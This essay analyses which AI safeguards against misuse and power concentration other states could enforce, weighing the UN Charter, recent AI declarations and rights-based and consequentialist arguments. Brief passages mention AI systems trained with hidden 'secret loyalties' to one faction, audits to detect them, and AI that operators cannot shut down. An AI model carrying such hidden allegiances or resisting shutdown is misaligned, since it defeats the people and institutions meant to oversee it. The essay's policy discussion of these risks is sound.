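# Which safeguards against AI misuse and concentration of power should be enforced internationally

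## What international enforcement means and which safeguards are at issue

Safeguards against AI abuse are rules, institutions and technical measures meant to stop a particular misuse of AI or concentration of power. Most are domestic, such as a parliament's ban on a practice, a court that hears complaints about it, or limits a company writes into its customer contracts. International enforcement is action by other states or an international body to make a state or company comply, ranging from required reporting to sanctions and force. The difficult question is whether other states may act when a government itself needs restraining because it has removed the limits on its own use of AI.

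An American dispute suggests how the case could arise. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that restricted the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to remove those limits. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign for international limits on AI, describe this as encouraging, and add that over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own firms to uphold the same limits. A less encouraging reading is that the limits were contract terms that a supplier was defending against its own customer, without any other government involved, and a customer can often find another supplier.

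### Misuse and power concentration

AI misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm to others. Cyberattacks are a common example. In November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. People who carry out such attacks may want money or disruption without seeking political power.

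Power concentration is a small group gaining control over a state, an economy or the world that others can no longer check or reverse. Suppose a president replaces most of the army and the civil service with AI systems that follow presidential orders. Nobody has come to harm yet. But soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order, and courts and elections depend on that possibility more than their written powers suggest. (Other routes to an AI-enabled coup include secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group.)

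Mass surveillance counts as both AI misuse and concentration of power. A security service that uses AI to read every citizen's messages wrongs the people it watches. If it then arrests opposition organisers before they can meet, it also removes the people who might have voted the government out.

The distinction matters for enforcement because the culprit is usually different. A government generally wants to catch criminals and terrorists who misuse AI on its own territory, and it may welcome foreign help. When power is concentrating, the government may be the culprit, and asking it to police itself achieves little. An accountable institution could stop it, meaning a court, legislature, regulator or election body that can make those in power explain themselves and can correct or remove them. A committee that may question a minister does not qualify if the minister can dissolve it.

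### The candidate safeguards

Proposals fall into roughly five groups, and they differ a good deal in how much of a breach an outsider could see.

- Bans on particular uses tell a state or company what it may not do with a system that it may lawfully own. The organisers of the Global Call give examples: handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people without meaningful human control, social scoring, mass surveillance, and manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts. A forbidden use can look from outside much like a permitted one.
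- Controls on dangerous capabilities apply to the system, whoever holds it. The same organisers suggest prohibiting the deployment of AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and the development of AI that operators cannot shut down once they lose control of it. Evaluators can test for some of these capabilities without watching any user.
- Independent courts and legislatures are much older than AI. They matter here because they can stop a use of AI that nobody thought to ban in advance.
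- Audits of AI systems bring in outside experts to test a model, or to check whether a company's internal controls work. An auditor might look for a secret loyalty, for instance.
- Shared control of compute (the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems) would give several parties a veto over large computing projects, so that none could carry one out alone. Chips are physical objects and inspectors can count them, which is harder to do with software.

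### The steps of enforcement and the UN Charter

The Charter of the United Nations (1945) sets the outer limits on what states may do to one another. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace. A separate rule of customary law applies to states and forbids them to coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself.

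Which matters count as domestic is less settled than governments under criticism tend to claim. In its 1923 opinion on nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that whether a matter is domestic depends on how international relations develop, and that a state's treaty obligations limit its freedom even in matters otherwise left to it. A government that has joined a treaty on AI surveillance therefore cannot dismiss a complaint under that treaty as interference. A government outside the treaty has a stronger case for calling the complaint interference, though it may still have duties under general human rights law.

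Reporting is the mildest step. A state or company must tell an international body what it is doing, and the body may publish what it learns. For states, the duty normally comes from a treaty. The UN Charter also lets the General Assembly discuss almost any question within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which members may ignore.

Inspection goes further, because outsiders enter a site or examine a system themselves. It too normally requires consent, which states give in advance by treaty. The Security Council can impose inspections under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but that was after Iraq had lost a war.

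A court judgment turns an accusation into a legal finding. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind the parties. If the losing state does not comply, Article 94 of the UN Charter allows the other state to ask the Security Council to act, but the Council is not required to.

Suspension of membership takes away a state's voice or vote in an organisation. Article 5 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to suspend a member, but only on the Security Council's recommendation and only after the Council has taken preventive or enforcement action against that member. The UN has never used Article 5. Regional organisations set their own suspension rules, and some suspend members quite often.

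States acting alone have the most freedom when they use trade and financial sanctions. A state may stop selling chips to another state, or end its aid, if doing so breaks none of its own legal obligations. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries. A sanction that would otherwise be unlawful needs a justification, usually that it is a proportionate response to a wrong the target has already done to the state imposing it. Lawyers dispute whether other states may take such countermeasures when a government wrongs only its own citizens, and the UN's International Law Commission left the question open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The Security Council can settle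 the matter in a given case by requiring every UN member to impose sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter.

Force is the last step, and the UN Charter permits it in two cases. Article 51 preserves self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and Article 42 lets the Security Council authorise military action when it judges that sanctions would be inadequate. Under Article 53, regional organisations also need the Council's authorisation. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that force could not be an appropriate way to secure respect for human rights, and that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those the state has accepted.

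Before it can use Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has sometimes interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. After soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, it imposed an oil and arms embargo in 1993 and authorised a multinational force in 1994, while describing the circumstances as exceptional. So it could in principle act against a seizure of power inside one country. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, and both governments can veto any Chapter VII measure against themselves.

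International law therefore allows other states some responses when a government takes the limits off its own AI. They may criticise it, stop cooperating with it and often stop trading with it. They may take it to court or send inspectors if it has agreed to that beforehand. They may not invade it for that reason alone.

### What recent commitments would enforce

Since so much depends on what governments have agreed to in advance, the recent declarations on AI deserve a close look.

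The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, covers enforcement in the most detail. Its signatories are private individuals and organisations: more than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and over 90 organisations. They urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, suggest that a treaty could harmonise the rules, national regulators could license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify compliance. None of this exists yet, and a government that ignores the Call faces no penalty.

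The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. They do cite one precedent that bears directly on governments, a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states adopted. It is not a treaty and carries no penalty. Mass surveillance is also missing from the six areas of concern that the organisers say came up at every workshop they held. The six were help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Agreement seems easier to reach on these than on how governments watch their own citizens.

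A year later, on 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to evaluate the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). A company that breaks it would face embarrassment and perhaps scrutiny from a committee of about ten people, which Trump suggested might oversee the effort. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) includes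 the argument that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Even that would be American enforcement against American companies, since other states have no role in the accord.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, produced at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, involves several states. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and invites further endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI, so any count of signatories needs a date. The wording also changed. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety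 and security* (2026) include verification among the matters on which the participants want immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not.

The signatories' main concerns are dangerous misuse, especially in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI systems. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, build in ways to shut the models down, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The strictest clause commits signatories to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which leaves enforcement to each state. No clause sets out consequences for a breach, and the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with handling incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's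 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call has no signatories, so no country can yet breach it. Guterres could not have imposed such a framework himself. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets a Secretary-General bring a threat to the peace to the Security Council's attention, but the Council then decides what to do.

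On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, Burnham suggests that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, and calls the four guardrails the start of a conversation. Nobody else has signed the compact, and Burnham named no penalty for breaking it. Byrne also raised a problem with verification, or how outsiders check whether a party is keeping its commitment, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the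 evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company.

Weak first texts sometimes lead to strong ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. The White House accord could develop similarly, since it allows for turning its steps into law "over time". But the commitments in the White House and Paris texts, and the guardrails Burnham proposed, deal with what companies build and what criminals might do with it. None of them limits what a government may do with AI to its own people. The main exception is the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty.

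Preventing misuse can also conflict with preventing concentration of power. Burnham told the committee that developers should work out how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". That is a sensible enough measure against misuse, but it also concentrates capability, and it assumes that someone trustworthy decides who the good actors are and that those actors stay good.

### Four questions for comparing cases

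The safeguards in dispute range from controls on pathogen design to rules against coups, so a single verdict on international enforcement would not fit them all. Four questions make the cases easier to compare. No treaty or court has adopted these questions as a test, and one could reasonably choose others.

1. Who is wronged or harmed? The victims may be a country's own citizens, people abroad, or both. Foreign victims give other states an interest of their own. Where all the victims are at home, the case for outside action has to rest more heavily on what those people are owed.
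2. Why is domestic protection not enough? A working court or regulator usually knows the facts better than a foreign body does and answers to the people affected. The case for outsiders is stronger where the government has captured those institutions, or where the harm starts in a country whose law does not protect the victims.
3. Can outsiders verify a breach? If they cannot, sanctions will rest on suspicion, and states will find it easy to accuse their rivals and excuse their friends. The answer can differ for each part of the same agreement, since inspectors may be able to count chips without learning what anyone is running on them.
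4. Would enforcement do less harm than the breach? A reporting duty costs little even when it turns out to be unnecessary. Broad sanctions can impoverish people who had no say in the offence, and war can kill them, so the same breach might justify inspection and still not justify anything harsher.

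## The argument from rights and its difficulties

Under a rights-based argument, other states should enforce a safeguard because people have a right to it, whatever else enforcement achieves. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps.

1. People have a right to something, such as privacy.
2. AI poses a standard threat to it, meaning a common and predictable danger that a society can guard against.
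3. Meeting the threat requires a particular safeguard.
4. The people's own state fails to provide that safeguard.
5. Outsiders therefore may act to secure it, or perhaps must.

The term "standard threat" comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that to have a right is to have a social guarantee against such threats. A right to walk home safely means little in a city without police or an equivalent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws on Shue to point out that standard threats change over time, so digital technology may entitle people to protections they never had to claim from the state before. On this view, someone can object to a secret loyalty in an AI system used by police without claiming a new right against secret loyalties, because the system threatens rights that people already have.

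The first four steps concern people and their own government. Other governments enter only at step 5, and most of the difficulties arise there.

### Which step carries the weight

The main treaty on these rights is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

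Article 6 forbids arbitrary deprivation of life, and states may not suspend it even in a public emergency. Hardly anyone disputes this right, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would plainly threaten life, but whether a given model can do so is a factual question on which evaluators may disagree.

The third step is the hard one for privacy. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. AI clearly threatens this, since it can read every message in a country, which no secret police could do by hand. But a government can pass a law that authorises the reading and then argue that the law is proportionate. Someone can also accept the right to privacy and still reject a ban on mass surveillance, a requirement that a judge approve each search, or an independent watchdog.

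Article 25 gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, and to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections with universal and equal suffrage. The text is clear, but step 1 is still the contested one. Several parties to the Covenant hold no competitive elections, and philosophers disagree about whether equal political participation is one of the rights whose violation concerns outsiders.

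Article 2(3) promises an effective remedy to anyone whose Covenant rights the state has violated, even if officials committed the violation. A remedy is a form of domestic protection, so the argument here depends on step 4. If a president has closed the courts or filled them with loyalists, people have already lost that remedy, and outsiders can see this without knowing much about the president's AI systems. Article 2(3) may be the most useful provision in the Covenant for accountable institutions, because it covers courts and complaints bodies without relying on any theory of democracy. However, it only gives individuals a remedy for violations of their other rights, and does not give a legislature the power to remove a president.

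### Two accounts of human rights

On the older account, human rights are claims people have simply as human beings. John Locke thought people would have natural rights even without a government. James Griffin, in *On Human Rights* (2008), bases human rights on the capacity to choose and pursue a worthwhile life. This account explains why torture wrongs the victim, whatever other governments think of it. It has more trouble explaining rights that presuppose institutions. Joshua Cohen, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), notes that nobody could have a right to a fair hearing in a world without courts, yet the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes that right.

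The other account starts from the role human rights play in international politics, as standards whose breach gives outsiders a reason to act. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls kept the list short: freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and a few others. He thought that a society that honours these rights gives other peoples no justification for sanctions or invasion, even if it is unjust in other ways. His list omits an equal right to take part in politics.

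Joseph Raz, in *Human Rights without Foundations* (2010), set out what someone who claims a human right has to show. A person's interest must be important enough to ground a right, the state must have a duty to respect or promote that interest, and the state must have no immunity from outside interference on the matter. Because of the last requirement, a state can exceed its authority without violating a human right. A government that taxes its citizens unfairly, for example, may exceed its rightful authority, but other states may not intervene to stop it.

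Charles Beitz argued in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009) that each state must protect its people's urgent interests against standard threats, and that if it fails, outsiders who are able and well placed to help have a reason to act. They might demand an explanation, offer aid, apply economic pressure, change policies of their own that contribute to the harm or, in the extreme case, use force.

Choosing a different definition of human rights does not make enforcement easier to justify, because it only moves the difficulty to another step of the argument. If human rights are claims that people have as human beings, step 1 is fairly easy, but step 5 needs a separate argument. If a human right is by definition something that outsiders have a reason to protect, step 5 follows almost automatically, but step 1 then requires proof that the state has no immunity.

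The political account also seems to have the awkward implication that citizens would have fewer human rights if their state became too powerful for anyone to confront safely. A defender can answer that outsiders would still have a reason to act, even if the danger of war outweighed it. This seems right, but it means that enforcement may be hardest to justify against the states most able to abuse advanced AI.

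### The dispute over a human right to democracy

In 1992 the international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that democracy was becoming a legal entitlement that international bodies would promote and protect. He based this on what states were doing. By late 1991 more than 110 governments had legally committed themselves to open, multiparty elections with a secret ballot and universal franchise. International bodies had also begun to respond when soldiers overturned election results. Both the Organization of American States and the UN General Assembly condemned the 1991 coup in Haiti (Ginsburg 2018, *Introduction to the Symposium on Thomas Franck Emerging Right to Democratic Governance*).

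Two years later Franck (1994), in *The Democratic Entitlement*, was more cautious. He thought it premature to say that every state already had a duty to govern itself democratically, but he saw such a duty forming, owed both to a state's own citizens and to all other states. A citizen who could not take part in politics might then have a case before an international body, which could order a remedy. Franck thought governments were willing to accept this because they would give up a little sovereignty in exchange for legitimacy, and with it loans, aid and better terms of trade. He answered the objection that electoral democracy is a Western idea by citing the UN ambassadors of Ethiopia and Sierra Leone, who had emphatically rejected that claim at a conference that January.

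As a minimum standard, Franck proposed a presumption in favour of government by the free, equal and secret expression of the popular will. A state could rebut it by showing that a departure was necessary and proper in a free society. By that test, the United States can retain its life-tenured judges and its unequally weighted Senate, and Germany can keep parties with less than five per cent of the vote out of parliament. So the entitlement allows for courts that overrule elected politicians.

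The argument from rights applies easily to a junta that deposes an elected president, but less easily to a president who gradually takes over the legislature's functions by decree or fills the courts with allies, because Franck's 1992 article did not define democracy precisely enough to tell when a state has stopped being a democracy. AI could make the gradual route more attractive, since a president can automate one ministry after another without any single step that looks like a coup.

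Cohen agrees that justice requires democracy in every society, but he denies that democracy is a human right. Human rights, in his view, are the part of justice that people from very different religious and philosophical traditions can reasonably share, and for which all societies may hold one another responsible. They protect membership, which means that a society must take each person's good into account both in how it makes decisions and in what it decides. Democracy is more demanding because it requires treating citizens as equals with equal political rights.

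Membership still demands a good deal of a government. Cohen sets three conditions for what he calls collective self-determination.

- The people who must obey binding decisions have their differing interests and views represented in the political process that makes those decisions and can call them to account.
- Everyone has the right to dissent from those decisions and to appeal against them.
- The government normally explains its decisions in public, by reference to the common good of the whole society.

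A country could meet all three and still have an official religion, reserve public offices for its followers, and let separate social groups choose representatives without competing parties. Cohen would call this unjust, but he would also say that outsiders should not demand change in the name of human rights.

He gives three reasons. First, a people's right to run its own affairs matters even when it runs them imperfectly, especially where democratic ideas have little influence on its political culture. Second, citizens can have a duty to obey laws that are not fully just, and it would be odd for foreigners to overthrow by force laws that the citizens ought to obey. Third, reasonable people disagree about justice, so the standard that every society must meet should be lower than any one reasonable person's own standard.

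One objection is that Cohen's demanding definition of democracy makes his case too easy. Perhaps there is no human right to full political equality, but there is one to regular competitive elections. Cohen doubts even this, and his example of separate representation for social groups would also fail to meet Franck's minimum, so the two disagree about more than the definition of democracy.

Another objection points to what tends to happen without democracy, such as famine, tyranny and war. Cohen replies that it is hard to know what to blame. China had a terrible famine after the Great Leap Forward, but it lacked a free press and the rule of law as well as elections. (Thomas Christiano's argument for a right to democracy also relies on how undemocratic governments treat people, and so belongs with the argument from consequences.)

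The choice between Franck's and Cohen's views greatly affects what outsiders could demand of stable, undemocratic states that have never promised their people a vote, but it matters less than one might expect for the worst seizures of power. A monarchy might have an appointed council that represents every province, courts that hear appeals against AI surveillance, and ministers who publish reasons for their decisions. It would pass Cohen's test but fail Franck's, because nobody votes. If the king then dissolved the council, closed the courts to complaints and had an automated police force detain anyone who objected, the monarchy would fail both tests.

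Cohen's opponents could also argue from his own premises. Even if democracy is not itself a human right, it could be the safeguard that step 3 requires. A ruler who needs the cooperation of soldiers and clerks has some reason to hear appeals and tolerate dissent. If AI replaces them, that reason weakens, and people may be unable to keep their membership rights without the power to vote the ruler out. This is an empirical claim, and so far there is little direct evidence for it. But if it is true, Cohen's theory leaves room for enforcing elections as a safeguard for membership rights.

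### Who may enforce a right

A citizen's right against a government does not by itself permit other governments to punish it. Similarly, if a man breaks a promise to his sister, she has a claim against him, but this does not entitle the neighbour to seize his car.

The best reply is that governments have made their promises to one another as well. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, said in 2004 that every party has a legal interest in every other party's compliance. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the UN torture convention in 2012, when it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. The court held that Belgium did not need to have suffered any special injury.

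This answers the neighbour objection for states that have joined the relevant treaty, but it allows only fairly mild enforcement. The ICCPR has no clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. Article 41 lets a party complain about another to the Human Rights Committee if both have accepted the procedure, but this can lead at most to a report and an attempt at conciliation. States have been very reluctant to use it.

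Cohen argues that who should enforce rights, and how, depends on the case. The enforcer might be a court, a regional body, a single state or a private organisation, and the means range from monitoring to public shaming, sanctions and force. The main responsibility usually stays with each society. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether anyone *must* act. If every state has a reason to stop an abuse but none has a particular duty to, each can wait for the others.

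A treaty on AI could specify which body investigates, which breaches trigger a response and what steps follow. Much of its legal authority would come from the consent of the states that joined. The right would explain why states ought to consent and why others may criticise those that refuse.

### Self-determination

Michael Walzer gave the classic defence of non-intervention. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that foreigners should normally presume that a government fits its people, even if it oppresses them. In his view, the citizens may rebel, but foreigners should not do it for them. He allowed exceptions, most importantly when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people.

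In a 1980 essay, Walzer imagined that Sweden had a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn the Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats and leave them with no sense of loss. He thought Sweden should not use it, because the Algerians' own religion and politics have value for them. A foreign government that used highly persuasive AI to convert a population to democracy would be doing something similar.

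Cohen's reasons for tolerating undemocratic societies support the same conclusion. Cohen also warns of a practical risk, since some political scientists have found that countries without strong institutions often become more belligerent as they democratise. Outsiders who force elections on such a country would also have to build the courts and administration that make elections work, and they seldom stay long enough to do so.

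Advanced AI could weaken Walzer's presumption, which is plausible partly because tyrants have needed help. A government falls if enough soldiers desert and enough officials stop turning up, so its survival is some evidence of what its people will put up with. A government that watches everyone with AI and polices them with machines can survive without that help. Its people may be quiet because they are content or because they cannot organise, and foreigners no longer have their main reason for presuming that they are content.

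This is a good reply, but it justifies less than its supporters may want. It supports helping people recover the ability to choose their government, for instance by restoring independent courts and private communication, but not choosing a government for them. It also does not make invasion acceptable, because Walzer's worry about foreign armies still applies when the local police are robots. Milder measures avoid much of the problem. If a state refuses to sell surveillance systems to a dictator, the dictator's subjects are at least as free to decide their own future as they were before.

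### Selective enforcement by powerful states

Powerful states tend to enforce rights against their rivals and overlook the same violations by their allies. When the Egyptian army removed an elected president in 2013, the US government declined to say whether this was a coup, and so avoided applying a law that cuts off most aid to governments that take power in a coup.

AI gives more cause for this worry. The countries whose chips and cloud services give them the most leverage over AI could impose a safeguard on a weaker state while ignoring it themselves, and the United States and China would veto any Security Council response.

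One reply is that unequal enforcement does not excuse the offender. A police officer who never investigates friends is corrupt, but the burglars the officer arrests are still guilty. Likewise, people under surveillance in one country do not lose their right to privacy because nobody helped people in a neighboring country. This is correct as a point about rights, but it gives the target of enforcement little reason to trust the enforcer. A state that regularly chooses its targets based on its alliances may not be enforcing the rule at all.

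Franck's 1992 article proposed a remedy for this problem. He urged all states to renounce the use of force to impose democracy without Security Council approval, and he wanted the older democracies to be the first to admit election observers. Similarly, states that want to inspect foreign AI laboratories could open their own to inspection first. But requiring Security Council approval brings back the veto, so Franck's rule would prevent some abuses by powerful states and leave others unaddressed. That seems acceptable for military force but less so for reporting or inspection. For those milder steps, a standing body that applies the same published trigger to every member would probably do more good.

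### When the threat comes from a company

Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, but human rights law mainly governs what states do to people. A company that releases a model able to design pathogens does not itself breach the ICCPR. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) acknowledges this gap. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid causing harm and address any they cause, but the principles are not legally binding.

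Their solution is to argue that the right to life obliges governments to regulate AI, whoever develops it.

- States must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In General Comment 36, its 2019 guidance on Article 6, the Human Rights Committee calls for due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, and says that a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies.
- The threat need not come from the state, or even from a person. The same guidance covers disease, industrial accidents and damage to the environment.
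- Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for waiting. This is the precautionary principle, which General Comment 36 endorses for environmental threats, and which the three authors extend to AI.
- Governments must therefore pass laws on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of the dangerous activity, and hold those at fault to account.
- The duty crosses borders. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant harm abroad from activities on their territory.

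The article is about AI escaping control and causing human extinction. Its reasoning seems to apply at least as well to misuse, since regulators have long had to deal with people who use dangerous products to harm others. The reasoning also gives foreign victims a claim of their own, which is hard to establish with most rights-based arguments.

The argument is weakest where it extends precaution to AI. Critics say that precaution would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative dangers. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. That may be good policy, but it does not establish what the law is. The legal authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite mostly concern pollution, climate and public health. One is *Daniel Billy v. Australia*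 (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found violations of the islanders' rights to private life and culture, but not of their right to life.

Enforcement is a further problem. One argument for using human rights law is that it already has courts and committees that hear complaints. But the United States has not accepted individual complaints under the ICCPR or the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, and China has not ratified the Covenant. The right to life also binds both countries as customary law, but a complainant still needs a court or committee that can hear the case. And states have some freedom in how they protect life, so a government could argue that a fairly weak licensing scheme was enough.

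*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a treaty requiring AI systems to respect negative rights, which are rights against interference, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. Manufacturers and operators would be legally responsible for breaches, and national courts would hear most cases. Cases would go to the international level when a state itself seemed to be breaking the treaty or failing to protect people. An AI system's conduct would count as compliant if the treaty's courts and commissions would judge it so. Developers would train their systems to predict those judgments and reject any plan likely to be judged a breach.

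The paper leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to have something provided, for two reasons. It would be strange to require every AI system to supply health care or pensions, and governments agree more widely on negative rights, which criminal law already protects almost everywhere. The paper suggests that even authoritarian governments do not want AI violating people's rights in their streets.

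That is believable when the AI acts against the government's wishes, but much less so when it is following the interior ministry's orders, and Bajgar and Horenovsky set military and other security uses aside. Their treaty could therefore stop a private owner from using a household robot to poison a neighbour, but it would not cover a security service's use of AI to track dissidents. It would also leave out elections and working courts, because a state has to provide them. Gabriel notes that negative rights have wide support but limited scope, while positive rights offer more guidance but attract less agreement. A narrow list of rights seems reasonable for a treaty against private misuse if it gets more governments to join, but it would omit most of what a treaty against power concentration would need to contain.

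### Whether rights-based AI law is really about rights

The European Union is the usual example of rights-based AI regulation. Its data protection law, the GDPR, lets people see, correct and sometimes erase what organisations hold about them, and its AI Act refers often to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has done much to popularise this picture of a human-centred European model.

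Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that it is misleading to describe EU AI regulation as rights-based. In their view, EU law uses rights as tools for managing risk, slowing disruptive technology and keeping a union of many states stable. They trace this approach from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the EU's limits on national deficits, then compare European and American law in five areas, including data privacy, health care and misinformation. They dispute the assumption that any country that cares about rights should copy the European approach, but they do not claim that the American one is better.

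The historical part of this argument is a weak case against the rights themselves. It may explain why European governments wanted these laws, but a person who makes a company delete a file has used a right, whatever the legislators intended. The penalties can also be substantial, as when France's regulator fined Google €50 million for telling users too little about targeted advertising. The criticism fits the AI Act better, because the Act sorts systems by risk and places most duties on the companies that provide or use them. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where people would most need a right against their own government.

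If Mei and Sag are even partly correct, calling a safeguard "rights-based" is not enough to show that other countries should adopt it, let alone that they should be forced to. Foreign companies often follow EU rules, but Mei and Sag point out that they do so largely because the European market is too big to lose. Their compliance is evidence of the EU's economic power, but a rule's defenders still have to show that it reduces the danger without imposing too great a burden.

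## The argument from consequences and its difficulties

Under an instrumental argument, other states should enforce a safeguard because doing so prevents more harm than it causes. A government can accept this without holding any view about what human rights are. One that has never ratified the ICCPR may still want its neighbours to stop criminals from designing pathogens. But the argument depends on what enforcement would achieve, and there is little experience of enforcing AI safeguards.

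### Why a state's own efforts may fall short

A state can deal with most dangers on its own territory by itself, so supporters of the argument have to explain why outsiders should be involved. They usually give three reasons.

One reason to enforce safeguards internationally is that harm crosses borders. A government that leaves dangerous technology unregulated saves itself money and trouble, while people in other countries bear much of the risk. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* applies this to companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A supplier in a country without screening rules can attract customers whom other suppliers would turn away, so even a strict national law protects a country only partly.

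Competition can also weaken safeguards. Suppose two rival countries would both prefer that each test its AI systems carefully before giving them to its army. If each fears that the other will skip the tests and get ahead, both may skip them and end up worse off than if they had tested. A rule that binds both countries could change this if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the advantage of skipping the tests.

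In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) instead see competition between states as a reason for the United States to talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They expect states to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and rivals to use any American restraint to catch up. Checking compliance would also require deep access to models, data and code, which they think states and companies are very unlikely to grant.

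This is a good objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but it is weaker where inspectors have something physical to count. McBride and Thierer accept that monitoring can work for weapons whose components are scarce, expensive or hard to move, though they doubt this will remain true of AI for long. Their alternative also does not solve the original problem, since a country determined to stay ahead gives its rival more reason to skip tests.

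The remaining reason is that some losses of power may be permanent. A regulator that wrongly approves a drug can withdraw the approval, but if a faction uses AI to seize a state, there may be nobody left who can remove it. It is therefore worth acting earlier, and on weaker evidence, than for a reversible mistake. The same risk is also a reason against enforcement, because an international body that controlled all advanced AI might be impossible to remove too.

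### The condition for enforcing a safeguard

Whatever the reason for involving outsiders, the instrumental argument recommends enforcement only when:

**expected harm prevented > cost of enforcement + expected harm from its abuse**

In symbols, this is (p₀ − p₁) × H > C + a × A. The probability of the harmful event is p₀ without enforcement and p₁ with it, and H is the harm if it happens. C is the burden of enforcement even when everyone behaves well. In the last term, a is the probability that people misuse the enforcement powers, and A is the resulting harm.

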